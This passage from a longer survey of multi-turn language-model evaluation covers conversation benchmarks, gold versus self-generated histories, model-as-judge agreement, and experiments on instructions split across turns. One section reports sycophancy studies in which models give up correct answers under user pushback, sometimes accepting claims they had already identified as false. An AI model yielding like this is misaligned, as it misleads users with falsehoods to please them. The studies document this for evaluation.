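The links are more informative because it is usually clearer which message someone is answering. GPT-5-mini scored about 70 on links when up to four messages came before the new one. Its score stayed fairly steady up to 16 messages and then dropped sharply, and Li and Carenini suggest that the model relies mainly on nearby messages. If so, it would do worst on links between distant messages, but they measured how much dialogue came before the new message, not how far back each link reached. Giving the models the correct links for all earlier messages, instead of the links they had predicted, helped only a little. So the models' mistakes here mostly did not come from earlier mistakes, unlike in the running-total experiments.

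Models show a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses on spoken meetings. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of four people designing a product together. Models that read only the transcript beat human judges at predicting who would speak next. The judges scored an F1 of only about 60, but they were not native speakers and had to remember the earlier conversation, which the models had in writing. People identified whom a speaker was addressing better than every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had the audio and video. Both people and models had the most trouble where the speaker changed often.

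*Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) likewise reports from earlier work that models are less reliable at identifying the addressee than at choosing a reply, especially when the speaker does not name anyone. A simple rule can score well on this task too. In *BEARING* (2026), the rule that people address whoever spoke just before them matched a language model's score on one of three sets of recordings when every kind of answer had equal weight.

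### Keeping a record of what the customer wants

Dialogue state tracking comes from the design of booking systems. In MultiWOZ, the best-known collection, customers ask about trains, hotels and restaurants, often several in one conversation. After each customer message, the model fills in a form. If Ines were the customer, the form after "For six, please" should read: restaurant = Thai place, day = Friday, people = 6. Paul would have entered time = 6:00 instead of people = 6. After Ines's correction, the form should show six people and a time of 8:00, with the restaurant and day unchanged.

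As *ESAinsTOD* (2026) explains, the usual score is joint goal accuracy, the share of customer messages after which every entry on the form exactly matches the answer key. This is strict, since a model that gets each of five entries right 95% of the time, independently, would get the whole form right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A mistake also counts again after every later message until the model fixes it, so one misreading at the start can make the form count as wrong throughout the conversation. Exact matching may also penalise harmless differences in wording.

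This format is the closest one here to the snowball problem, because the model has to replace old values and keep the others. But it tests only the details that the form has a field for. There is no field for Paul's promise to ask before paying a deposit, so a model could forget it and still get full marks.

### Recognising a good reply and writing one

Picking the right reply from four shows only that a model ranks that reply above the other three. Suppose a model gives the right reply a probability of 0.2% and each wrong one 0.1%. It will choose correctly every time, yet if it wrote its own reply, that reply would be outside the list 99.5% of the time. The test doesn't measure whether those other replies are any good. The list also helps the model by including an answer that it might never have generated.

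A model can predict the text of conversations fairly well and still fail to rank the right reply first. Cui and colleagues had GPT-2 choose the candidate reply to which it assigned the highest probability. It predicted the text of MuTual fairly well, with a perplexity of about 10, but chose the right reply only 33% of the time.

Nie and colleagues tried to turn recognition into better writing. They had a chatbot, BlenderBot, generate 40 possible replies at a time and used their contradiction detector to choose among them. By the detector's own count, contradictions fell from 29% to 1.1%. Human judges saw a much smaller improvement, from 31.8% to 25.6%. The chosen replies were those in which the detector found no fault, including many whose faults it could not see. (The conversations were ones in which half of the bot's original replies were contradictions, so these rates are higher than in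 normal use.)

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*. They gave eight models the same travel questions, with the same data, both on their own and as the last message of a conversation with a booking assistant. In one example, the user wants the last train that reaches London before sunset, and the prompt gives the time of sunset as 19:57. When asked the question on its own, the model correctly chose the 17:59 train. In the conversation, it put sunset at 21:20 and recommended a train that arrived at 21:27, which was after even that incorrect time. All eight models did worse in conversation. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the conversation having several turns, and less of it to the assistant's role and its access to search tools. They wrote the earlier turns themselves, so the gap did not come from the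 models building on their own earlier mistakes.

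## Scripted conversations in which the model must reply

A scripted test fixes the user's messages in advance and leaves the replies to the model. Every model gets the same messages, so scores are easy to compare, and researchers can rerun the test on new models. But a scripted user cannot react to the replies. If Ines's side of the dinner conversation were scripted, she would say "No, I meant six people, at eight" even if Paul had understood her the first time. If he made a mistake the script didn't cover, nobody would correct it.

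Authors get round this either by writing follow-ups that suit almost any reply, such as "now make it shorter", or by supplying the earlier replies as well, so that the model under test writes only the next one. Earlier replies that someone wrote or approved in advance are called a gold history, and the model's own earlier replies are called a self-generated history. A script with gold history can include a correction like Ines's, because its author knows which mistake came before it. But it leaves out the model's own mistakes, which may be part of what makes conversation hard.

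### Four benchmarks, 2023 to 2025

MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, has 80 conversations on eight topics, each with two user messages. GPT-4 grades the replies. Kwan, Zeng and colleagues argued in *MT-Eval* (2024) that so few conversations of that length could not capture what happens in longer ones. By 2025, MT-Bench also no longer separated the stronger models. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues report in *MultiChallenge* (2025) that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all had near-perfect scores on it. The shortness of the conversations can't fully explain those scores, since Laban and colleagues saw performance fall even with two user messages.

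MT-Eval has 168 conversations with about seven user messages each. Kwan and colleagues sorted real chats into four patterns and wrote scripts for each. In recollection, the user sets a rule at the start, such as beginning every reply with a word that starts with "c", and the model has to keep to it. In refinement, each message adds a constraint to an earlier instruction. In expansion, the user asks for a series of separate tasks on the same document, and in follow-up, the user asks about something in the model's last reply.

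Kwan and colleagues also wrote single-message versions of everything except the follow-ups, each containing the document and the relevant instructions. All eleven models had lower average scores in conversation. GPT-4 fell only from 9.17 to 8.84 out of 10. Llama-2-chat-13B fell from 7.55 to 5.47, which put it below Vicuna-13B, a model it had outscored on single messages.

The expansion conversations are nearly episodic, since one could grade each task separately, but every model did worse on them than on the single-message versions, unlike the two models that translated a German document in pieces. The distance between the document and the instructions about it may be part of the reason. When Kwan and colleagues inserted six unrelated exchanges between the two, four of five models scored lower. The same exchanges lowered scores less when they came before the document. GPT-4's scores hardly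 changed in either case.

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 1,388 conversations covering 13 tasks, including working out what a pronoun refers to, dropping a topic when the user does, and asking about an unclear request. GPT-4 drafted the conversations, and Bai and colleagues kept only those that all five human reviewers judged high quality. They used gold history throughout. Each conversation gets the score of its lowest-scoring reply, on the reasoning that one bad reply can ruin the whole conversation. GPT-4 ranked first of 21 models, with an average of 8.86 out of 10. The hardest task was solving mathematical problems that develop over several messages, on which the models averaged 3.61.

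MultiChallenge has 273 conversations with a fixed history, and the model writes only the last reply. That reply has to take into account something from earlier in the conversation that the last message doesn't repeat.

| Category | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | 113 | While choosing a restaurant, the user mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy. Later he asks for desserts to make for her. |
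| Instruction retention | 69 | The user rules out films with UK age ratings of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films. |
| Reliable version editing | 41 | After several changes to a schedule, the user wants to return to an earlier version. |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The user's last message conflicts with advice the assistant gave earlier. |

In one self-coherence conversation, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and tells the user to register it after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later says the device is connected and asks the assistant to confirm that all that's left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models agreed, which fits the user's last message but contradicts the instructions given a few messages earlier.

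The conversations average five turns, and longer ones were no harder than shorter ones. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues drafted the conversations with a program that played the user and tried to make an assistant fail. They picked the assistant at random from six leading models of 2024. Human editors then revised each draft and kept it only if at least three of the six models failed on it.

That filter guarantees low scores for those six models, so the results at release are best read as a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 41.4%, followed by o1-preview with 37.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20.0%. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B scored between 12% and 15%. All six are now old. Llama 3.3 70B was not used in the filter and still scored only 23.2%, so the filter does not fully explain the low scores. The categories are also small. With 50 conversations, a score near 45% has a margin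 of error of about 14 points either way, so a modest difference between two models within a category is weak evidence that one is better.

### Whose replies fill the history

In MT-Eval, the conversation history normally contains the model's own earlier replies. To find out how much this mattered, Kwan and colleagues repeated three of the four kinds of conversation with a gold history, which replaced the model's replies with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. The table gives scores out of 10 for two of these three kinds.

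| Model | Recollection, own replies | Recollection, gold replies | Refinement, own replies | Refinement, gold replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.71 | 9.89 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.64 | 7.32 | 6.37 | 7.15 |
| Qwen-chat-14B | 4.43 | 7.00 | 6.11 | 6.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 7.29 | 6.58 | 7.38 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.21 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 7.17 |

Gold history more than doubled Mixtral's recollection score. It made little difference to any model in expansion conversations, where the earlier replies belong to different tasks. GPT-4 gained almost nothing in any type of conversation, which Kwan and colleagues attribute to it making few mistakes. The gold replies also came from GPT-4, so they can't have differed much from its own.

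Gold history might help by removing mistakes that later replies would build on, or by giving the model good examples to imitate. An experiment on sorting documents into categories suggests both happen. Mixtral sorted 88% of documents correctly when it saw each one alone, 95% after a series of correctly labelled documents, and 57% after a series with random labels. The gain from correct labels was just as large when no earlier document belonged to the same category as the new one, so it did not depend on seeing the right label in use.

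The damage from wrong labels grew as the conversation went on. Vicuna-13B labelled 75% of documents correctly when each was presented alone, but with random labels in its history it got 62% right at the fifth document and 28% at the tenth. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because the user never objects to the random labels and a model could take them as the labelling the user wants.

Kwan and colleagues also read 200 of the replies that scored furthest below their single-message versions. In 99, the model had ignored an earlier instruction, and in 96 it had gone wrong because of an earlier error. Often a model had picked the wrong paragraph of a document at the start and then applied each new instruction to it. These were the worst cases, so the near-even split may not hold for ordinary failures.

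Bai and colleagues saw the same imitation but drew a different lesson from it. They tested ChatGLM3-6B, a small model, on two of their tasks. In one, the first message describes a job, such as turning sentences into polite requests, and the later messages supply the sentences. The model's scores rose from one message to the next when the history contained gold replies, but gradually fell when it contained the model's own. Bai and colleagues call the rise illusory, because the model was picking up the style and format of the gold replies. This is another reason they score a conversation by its worst reply. A model that fails early, before there is a pattern to copy, can't raise that score by copying one later.

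Which history to use therefore depends on the question. Self-generated history is closer to what a user gets, errors included. Gold history makes every model answer the same final message in the same circumstances, but it can make a model look capable of finishing a task that it could not have started. A low score with gold history is the more informative result, since the model then failed in spite of the help. (Researchers also replace earlier replies selectively to find out which part of a history causes a failure.)

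The difference between the two designs was visible before ChatGPT. Cui, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation*, had BART, a small model, hold conversations with itself and checked every reply with a contradiction detector trained on the DECODE examples. At the third reply, 98.2% of replies were coherent with a human-written history and 79.2% with a self-generated one. At the tenth turn, the figures were 93.3% and fewer than 30%. However, BART was playing both parts, so nobody else could steer the conversation back.

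### Patients' follow-up questions

GPT-4 or another program drafted many of the conversations in these benchmarks, but *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses questions that patients asked on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where medical professionals with verified credentials reply. It contains 2,437 threads in which every question received an answer, and three-quarters of them have exactly two follow-up questions. Munnangi and Savage gave five models the patients' questions from 238 threads, one question at a time, and kept each model's own answers in the conversation history. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the physician's and gave it full, half or no marks.

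GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3. Every thread has at least three questions, so the averages for all three cover the same patients.

The later questions may simply be harder. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians' answers. If a model's own mistakes were lowering its score on the third question, that score should have risen.

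| Model | First question | Third question, own answers in history | Third question, physicians' answers in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Three of the five models did worse with the physicians' answers, including GPT-5, which dropped nine points. Claude Haiku improved slightly, and Gemini's change could be due to chance. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions are harder in themselves and that failures in processing the context are not the main cause.

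The results count against accumulated mistakes as the main cause. They also address a mismatch in the design, where the patients were replying to a physician rather than to the model. A patient's question about "the second test you mentioned" makes no sense if the model mentioned only one. Using the physicians' answers removed this mismatch, and most scores still didn't rise.

But the experiment can't show that models handle context well. A model that has trouble using any conversation would also score badly with the physicians' answers in place. To tell whether a low score came from this trouble or from hard questions, one would have to rewrite each follow-up as a self-contained question and see whether the score rose. Kartáč and colleagues' travel questions allowed a similar comparison, and all eight models did worse in conversation.

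Oddly, GPT-5 does worse when the history contains better answers. Munnangi and Savage suggest that a model's own earlier answers give it something useful to build on. GPT-5 may also be imitating the physicians' brevity, since their answers averaged 62 words and its own averaged 386. An answer gets full marks only if it includes the warnings the physician gave, and a model that copied the physicians' brevity without knowing which points they would have kept could easily leave one out.

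Munnangi and Savage also found that wrong answers tend to follow one another, which they describe as errors compounding. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time just after a wrong answer, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. However, a thread about an obscure condition could produce several wrong answers in a row even if the model answered each question independently, and GPT-5's lower score with correct answers in its history makes this the more likely explanation.

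### When the user disputes a correct answer

In other scripts, the user openly disputes a correct answer, whereas the user with the e-reader only assumed something false. Such disputes suit a fixed script unusually well, because an objection such as "Are you sure?" fits almost any answer and the researcher already knows who is right. The script needs only two user messages.

In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and three other researchers found that challenging models in this way lowered their accuracy. Neuroscience News' *AI's Vulnerability to Misguided Human Arguments* describes an Ohio State University study from the same year. In that study, ChatGPT accepted a user's incorrect arguments 22% to 70% of the time, depending on the question set, often even when it had been confident of its answer.

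Changing an answer when the user objects is only a fault if the first answer was right. MT-Bench-101 therefore has one task in which the user objects to a correct answer and another in which the user points out a real mistake. Llama-2-7B scored 8.45 out of 10 when the user was right and 4.97 when the user was wrong, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that nearly always yields. GPT-4 scored 9.36 and 9.52 respectively. A test with only unjustified objections would give top marks to a model that never changed its answer, and models do sometimes hold on to wrong answers. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants at BCG challenged a model's business advice, the model defended its original answer harder the more they pressed, even when it was wrong.

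University of Arizona News' *Study*, from September 2026, reports on longer conversations with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In one part, the researchers recorded whether each model came to affirm false statements that were repeated during the conversation. GPT-3.5 did so most readily and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least readily. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, so a test that stopped after one reply could have recorded either acceptance or rejection.

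DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest of the seven models to persuade with increasingly argumentative messages. It was also one of four that corrected every error when given a second chance. A model that readily changes its answer would produce both results, but much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent persuadability came from sarcastic replies that nobody could interpret reliably. The models were already dated when the results appeared. Stuff (2026) describes related research in which models judged whether statements were true, then were pressured in a separate conversation to accept the false ones. They sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false, so ignorance can't explain those cases.

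In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a larger test at the COP31 climate conference, in the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* The researchers tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that the models were 90% accurate on neutral questions.

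The researchers then had the user repeatedly dispute correct answers from 15 of the models. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points for all 15, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. When a model abandoned a correct answer, it did so at the first objection about 80% of the time.

International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) overstates how completely the models gave way. If they started at about 90% accuracy, a fall of 35 points would still leave them right more than half the time, so each model presumably gave way on some questions and held firm on others. If four in five reversals come at the first objection, a test with two user messages will find most of them, but it will make models that give way only after repeated objections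 look firmer than they are.

Objections of this kind test something narrower than following a conversation. A model that gives in may have understood every message but put too much weight on the user's approval. In the e-reader conversation, the reply also looks the same whether the model lost track of its own instructions or remembered them and agreed anyway.

### How far model judges agree with people

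All four benchmarks use a model to grade at least some of the replies, because human grading is slow and expensive. MT-Eval uses GPT-4 to rate each reply from 1 to 10, except where a simple rule can grade it. On 180 replies that five people also rated, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, so one set of ratings accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. That is enough agreement to compare averages over hundreds of replies, but not to trust the rating of any single reply.

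Bai and colleagues report much closer agreement. On 100 conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 87% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. A judge close to the experts' consensus would get about the same figure as GPT-4, so the higher figure doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge than the experts. Suppose verdicts were simply pass or fail, and each expert independently matched the majority view with probability 0.887. Two experts would then agree 80% of the time (0.887² + 0.113²), and a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with any one expert 88.7% of the time.

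The agreement dropped to 77% without the detailed scoring guidelines that Bai and colleagues wrote for each task. Because GPT-4 might favour its own replies, they repeated the grading with a different judge, Qwen-72B-Chat, and got consistent rankings.

Detailed instructions can also make a judge too strict. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a model correctly says that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open, and the user replies that they thought it was Dominic Thiem. The model apologises, tells the user "You are correct", and then repeats that Djokovic won and Thiem did not. GPT-4 gave this 1 out of 10 for lack of confidence. The reply is muddled, but it gives the user the right name, and many people would probably score it above the minimum.

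MultiChallenge needed a different grading method. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues showed a judge the whole conversation and asked whether the last reply passed, it agreed with human raters only 37% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. The judge had to notice the same buried detail as the model it was grading, so it presumably passed many replies that had missed that detail. The researchers therefore had a person write a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. When the judge sees only that question and the last reply, it agrees with human raters 94% of the time.

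Most replies in this test fail, so a judge that failed every one of them would already agree with the human raters about 77% of the time. The 94% agreement is still good, but less impressive than it looks next to 37%. Because the question is narrow, the score also measures little about the quality of a reply beyond whether the model used the detail. A dull or badly explained recipe passes as long as it contains no nuts.

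Munnangi and Savage gave their judge the physician's answer, so it did not need to know the medicine. They leave checking its scores against physicians' ratings to future work, and the marking scheme may be harsher on later replies than on first ones. Patients sometimes follow up with only "That makes sense", and a physician may then explain which symptoms would need urgent care. A model that replies with a few kind words has responded to what the patient wrote, but the judge cannot give it any marks.

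## The same task given at once or in pieces

GPT-5 did worse on patients' third questions than on their first, which could have been due to either the conversation or the questions themselves. One way to separate the two is to give a model the same task in a single message and again over several, then compare the scores, as Laban and colleagues did. In their experiment, each model worked from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes, and a simulated user chose what to say next based on those replies, which a fixed script can't do.

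### One problem in two forms

Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. How much profit does he make? The increase is 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, which leaves a profit of $70,000. (A careless solver might take 150% of the whole $130,000, but that trap exists however the problem arrives.)

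In the piecemeal version, the user first says that their friend Josh has sold his home and asks what his profit was. The next three messages give the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value, one at a time. In the last, the user says that's all they know and asks again for the profit.

Suppose a model answers the opening message by making up a purchase price of $200,000, a sale price of $300,000 and an agent's fee of 6%. As each real figure arrives, the model replaces the invented one with it. By the end it has the right purchase price, repair bill and sale price, but it still subtracts a fee, now $12,000, and reports a profit of $58,000. None of the user's messages mentions a fee, so nothing prompts the model to drop it.

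In one real transcript from the experiment, the simulated user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries before saying what the pastries were. The model made up four kinds, including a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimated the calories in each. In later messages, the user said that Andrew had baked 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal blueberry muffin has 450. The model added the rolls and muffins to its list as types E and F, and recalculated some of its made-up pastries at mini size. It eventually got 40,000 calories for the rolls and, in its last reply, 45,000 for the muffins. It scored zero because it never added them to get 85,000.

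Laban and colleagues say that the invented pastries made the conversation needlessly complicated. That is plausible, but the final answer includes none of the pastries' calories. The model's last mistake was to calculate the calories for only the item in the latest message, instead of the total the user had asked for. As in the house example, the model kept something it should have dropped, but here it also dropped part of the user's request.

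### How the experiment worked

Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces they call "shards". A language model first cut an existing test question into segments that each held one piece of information. It then put the segment that gave the overall aim first and reworded the rest as things a user might say. The later shards had to make sense in any order. The researchers discarded any instruction with fewer than three segments.

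Rewording can lose information, so the researchers ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times with all the shards listed in one message, and ten times with that list shuffled. They kept an instruction only if both list versions scored at least 80% of the original's score. Two of them then reviewed every set of shards by hand.

The main experiment compared three ways of delivering an instruction. FULL gives the original instruction in one message, CONCAT gives the list of shards in one message, and SHARDED reveals the shards one turn at a time. CONCAT controls for the effect of rewording the instruction as shards. If models do well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the cause must be the delivery.

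GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see all the shards and the conversation so far, and it chose the shard that fitted best, such as one that answered a question the model had just asked. It was instructed to be lazy and brief, to reveal at most one shard per message, and never to repeat a shard or ask questions. If the model asked about something that wasn't in the shards, such as whether Josh had paid an agent's fee, the simulated user was to say something like "I don't know".

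GPT-4o-mini also sorted each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. When a reply contained an attempt, the software extracted the answer and scored it. Each conversation received the score of its best attempt. This favours SHARDED, because a problem in five shards gives the model up to five chances, while FULL and CONCAT give it one. A model could also get credit for a lucky guess before the user had supplied all the facts.

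There were six tasks, with 92 to 120 instructions each. The scores below are out of 100 and are averages of the results Laban and colleagues report for each model.

| Task | What the model has to produce | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function that passes a set of tests | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | A query that retrieves the right data | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music player | 90 | 89 | 51 |
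| Math | The answer to a school word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | A summary of twenty documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

### How much the models lost

The 15 models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the best available at the time. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each of the three forms, except that the summary task was too long for two models' context windows. The experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

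The average loss of 39% is relative to each model's FULL score, so a fall from 30 to 15 counts as much as a fall from 90 to 45. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command-A, which gained 0.2 points on table captions, so Laban and colleagues are almost right that every model got worse on every task.

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. The scores were partly guaranteed to be close, since the researchers had already removed instructions that models handled badly as lists. But that filter was meant to ensure that the shards still contained the whole task, and the CONCAT result confirms that they did. Smaller models were more sensitive to the rewording, with Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-13B and Claude 3 Haiku keeping between 86% and 92% of their FULL scores.

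Length is not the cause either, since all the tasks but the summaries typically needed fewer than 8,000 tokens.

Performance fell most on the database task, perhaps because a query passes only if it returns exactly the same results as a reference query on every test database. If a user first asks for "large stores" and the model guesses that they want each store's name and address, the query will fail unless the model later removes the address. An unnecessary line in a Python function, by contrast, may not affect the result.

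Scores fell by about a third on both the caption and summary tasks, which helps to rule out two other explanations for the losses. No language model played the user in these tasks, so a poor simulation of the user can't have caused the drop. The user also asked for a complete, updated answer on every turn, so the models weren't wrong to answer before they had all the material.

All 15 models are now old. The paper received one of two top awards at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and the award committee discussed its "use of dated models" but thought the conclusions still relevant to current ones (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Later studies have directly tested whether the conclusions still apply.

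### Good runs and bad runs

A chat model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Laban and colleagues used their ten runs per instruction to measure this. If the scores on N runs are S₁, S₂, …, S_N, then

P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N,

A = the 90th percentile of the scores,

U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

P is the average performance. A, or aptitude, is how well the model does on its best runs. U, or unreliability, is the gap between its best and worst runs. Each is calculated separately for every instruction and then averaged across instructions.

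The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary test of ten instructions, each run ten times. When the model gets each instruction in full, it always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth, for an average of 90. When it gets the instructions in pieces, the average drops to 60, which could happen in several ways.

| Results over ten runs of ten instructions | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
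| Full instructions: nine always right, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces: six always right, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces: six right seven times in ten, three right six times in ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| In pieces: three always right, five right six times in ten, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The paper gives an unreliability of 60 for the last row, but its example works out to 50. In the row where the model always gets six instructions right, it has lost the ability to follow three others. In the row below, it can still follow all nine, but none of them reliably. A user who starts again with the same request would gain nothing in the first case but might well succeed in the second.

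The actual results were closest to the mixed case. Aptitude fell by about 15%, from an average of 76 with FULL to 65 with SHARDED. Unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. The 10th percentile fell from about 53 to 15, so the models' bad runs worsened much more than their good runs did.

In the single-message tests, stronger models were also more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unreliability of 13 points, compared with 49 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the instructions came in pieces, that advantage nearly disappeared, with Gemini's unreliability rising to 50 points and Llama's to 56.

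The name "aptitude" overstates what the measure captures, though. Four of the six tasks are marked simply right or wrong, and on those a model that succeeds in only two runs out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100. Unreliability is close to 100 for any instruction that the model gets right in two to eight of the ten runs. A general decline in the chance of success will therefore show up almost entirely as unreliability. For example, if a model had a 90% chance of getting each instruction right on any run, its unreliability over ten runs would average about 30 points, using the usual way of calculating percentiles. If that chance fell to 60% for every instruction, unreliability would rise to about 96, while aptitude would barely change.

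For most instructions, the same model given the same shards sometimes got the right answer, so most of the failures were avoidable. The result doesn't show that conversation adds a special kind of randomness on top of making models worse.

### Two messages are enough

A fair objection to the main experiment is that real users rarely give out one fact at a time. To address this, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions that had each been split into eight shards and merged the shards into seven, six and so on down to one, which changed the number of messages but not the content. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with ten conversations for each version of each instruction.

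| Number of shards | GPT-4o: good runs | GPT-4o: bad runs | GPT-4o: gap | GPT-4o-mini: good runs | GPT-4o-mini: bad runs | GPT-4o-mini: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 19 | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 49 | 68 | 23 | 45 |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 65 | 74 | 16 | 58 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 71 | 69 | 13 | 56 |

Unreliability is the gap between a model's 90th-percentile score (its "good runs") and its 10th-percentile score (its "bad runs"). When the task was split into two shards, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points to 49. Its score on bad runs fell 43 points, more than it fell between two shards and eight. This is the most important finding for short dialogues, because it shows that much of the decline occurs with only two user messages.

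GPT-4o-mini's scores on good runs, by contrast, fell by 22 points with two shards, while its unreliability rose by only 13. Laban and colleagues describe the loss of aptitude in this experiment as minor, but that description fits GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini. They also conclude that the size of the shards makes no major difference to reliability, yet GPT-4o's unreliability kept growing, from 49 points with two shards to 71 with eight. Going from one message to two did the most harm, but finer splitting may have added to it.

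The sample is small, at 31 instructions. If each instruction had an unreliability of either 0 or 100, an average near 50 would have a standard error of about nine points. The jump from 19 to 49 is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between neighbouring rows could be.

The instructions were also harder than usual, with eight shards each, while most in the main experiment had three to five. A message containing half of an eight-shard instruction still leaves out several requirements, which Laban and colleagues say may explain why the first split hurt performance so much. A user who forgets one small detail and adds it in a second message leaves the model much less to guess, so the result doesn't show that every two-message chat lowers a model's reliability by 30 points.

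### Four behaviours that accompany failure

Laban and colleagues found four things that models did when they got lost in their conversations. The most striking is the early answering already described. Scores on code and arithmetic averaged 30.9 when models made their first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth.

Every model scored higher when it first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first fifth, but some models' scores didn't rise steadily in between. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when its first attempt came in the fourth fifth and 50.2 when it came in the last. OLMo-2-13B's score fell from 47.3 to 26.4 between the same two fifths. Testing whether waiting itself helps would require making a model wait in randomly chosen conversations.

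In piecemeal conversations, answers also got longer over successive attempts at code, database queries and summaries. The first attempt was about as long as an answer to the full instruction, but final attempts were 20% to 300% longer. Some of this growth may arise because conversations that reach a seventh or eighth attempt involve instructions with many requirements, which may need longer answers anyway.

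Comparing only correct answers avoids part of that problem. Correct database queries averaged 129 characters when the instructions came in pieces and 113 when they came all at once, and the difference was larger for correct programs. If models given the instructions in pieces succeeded mainly on easier problems, which have shorter solutions, the true difference is larger than measured. This is good evidence that old material stays in the answer, but weaker evidence that it causes failure, since all of these answers were correct.

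Models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, each message brought two new documents, and the model's citations showed which messages it had drawn on. By the eighth message, 20% of the citations were to documents from that message and only 8% to those from the second or third. The researchers assigned documents to messages at random, so this difference can't be due to the middle documents being less interesting.

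The citations favour the most recent message more clearly than the first. Laban and colleagues describe a preference for both the beginning and the end, but documents from the first message got 13% of the citations, about what they would get if the model treated all eight messages equally. Uneven citation can't explain failures in very short conversations, because after two messages the citations were split almost evenly, 48% to 49%. The analysis also doesn't link neglect of the middle to lower scores.

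Finally, models did worse in conversations where their replies were long. Laban and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of the instructions by ranking the ten runs of each model on each instruction by average reply length. The fifth with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. On code, scores fell from 55.3 to 42.5, but on tasks that involved commands to other software, the runs with the shortest replies scored lowest.

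Longer answers could still be a result of failure rather than its cause. A conversation ends as soon as the model gets the right answer, so a failing model makes more attempts, and later attempts tend to be longer. The summary task also had a 300-word limit, which models mostly kept to when they received everything at once but often exceeded in longer conversations. The researchers trimmed the overlong summaries before scoring them, which could itself have removed material that would have earned marks.

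The four behaviours could reinforce one another. A model that answers early has to invent details, long replies have room for more of them, and details that stay in the transcript make later answers longer. But this evidence is observational, and a common cause could make a model talk more, guess sooner and fail. Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's earlier messages, warning the model in advance and reducing the randomness of its output, but none of these closed the gap.

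### Tasks that survive being split

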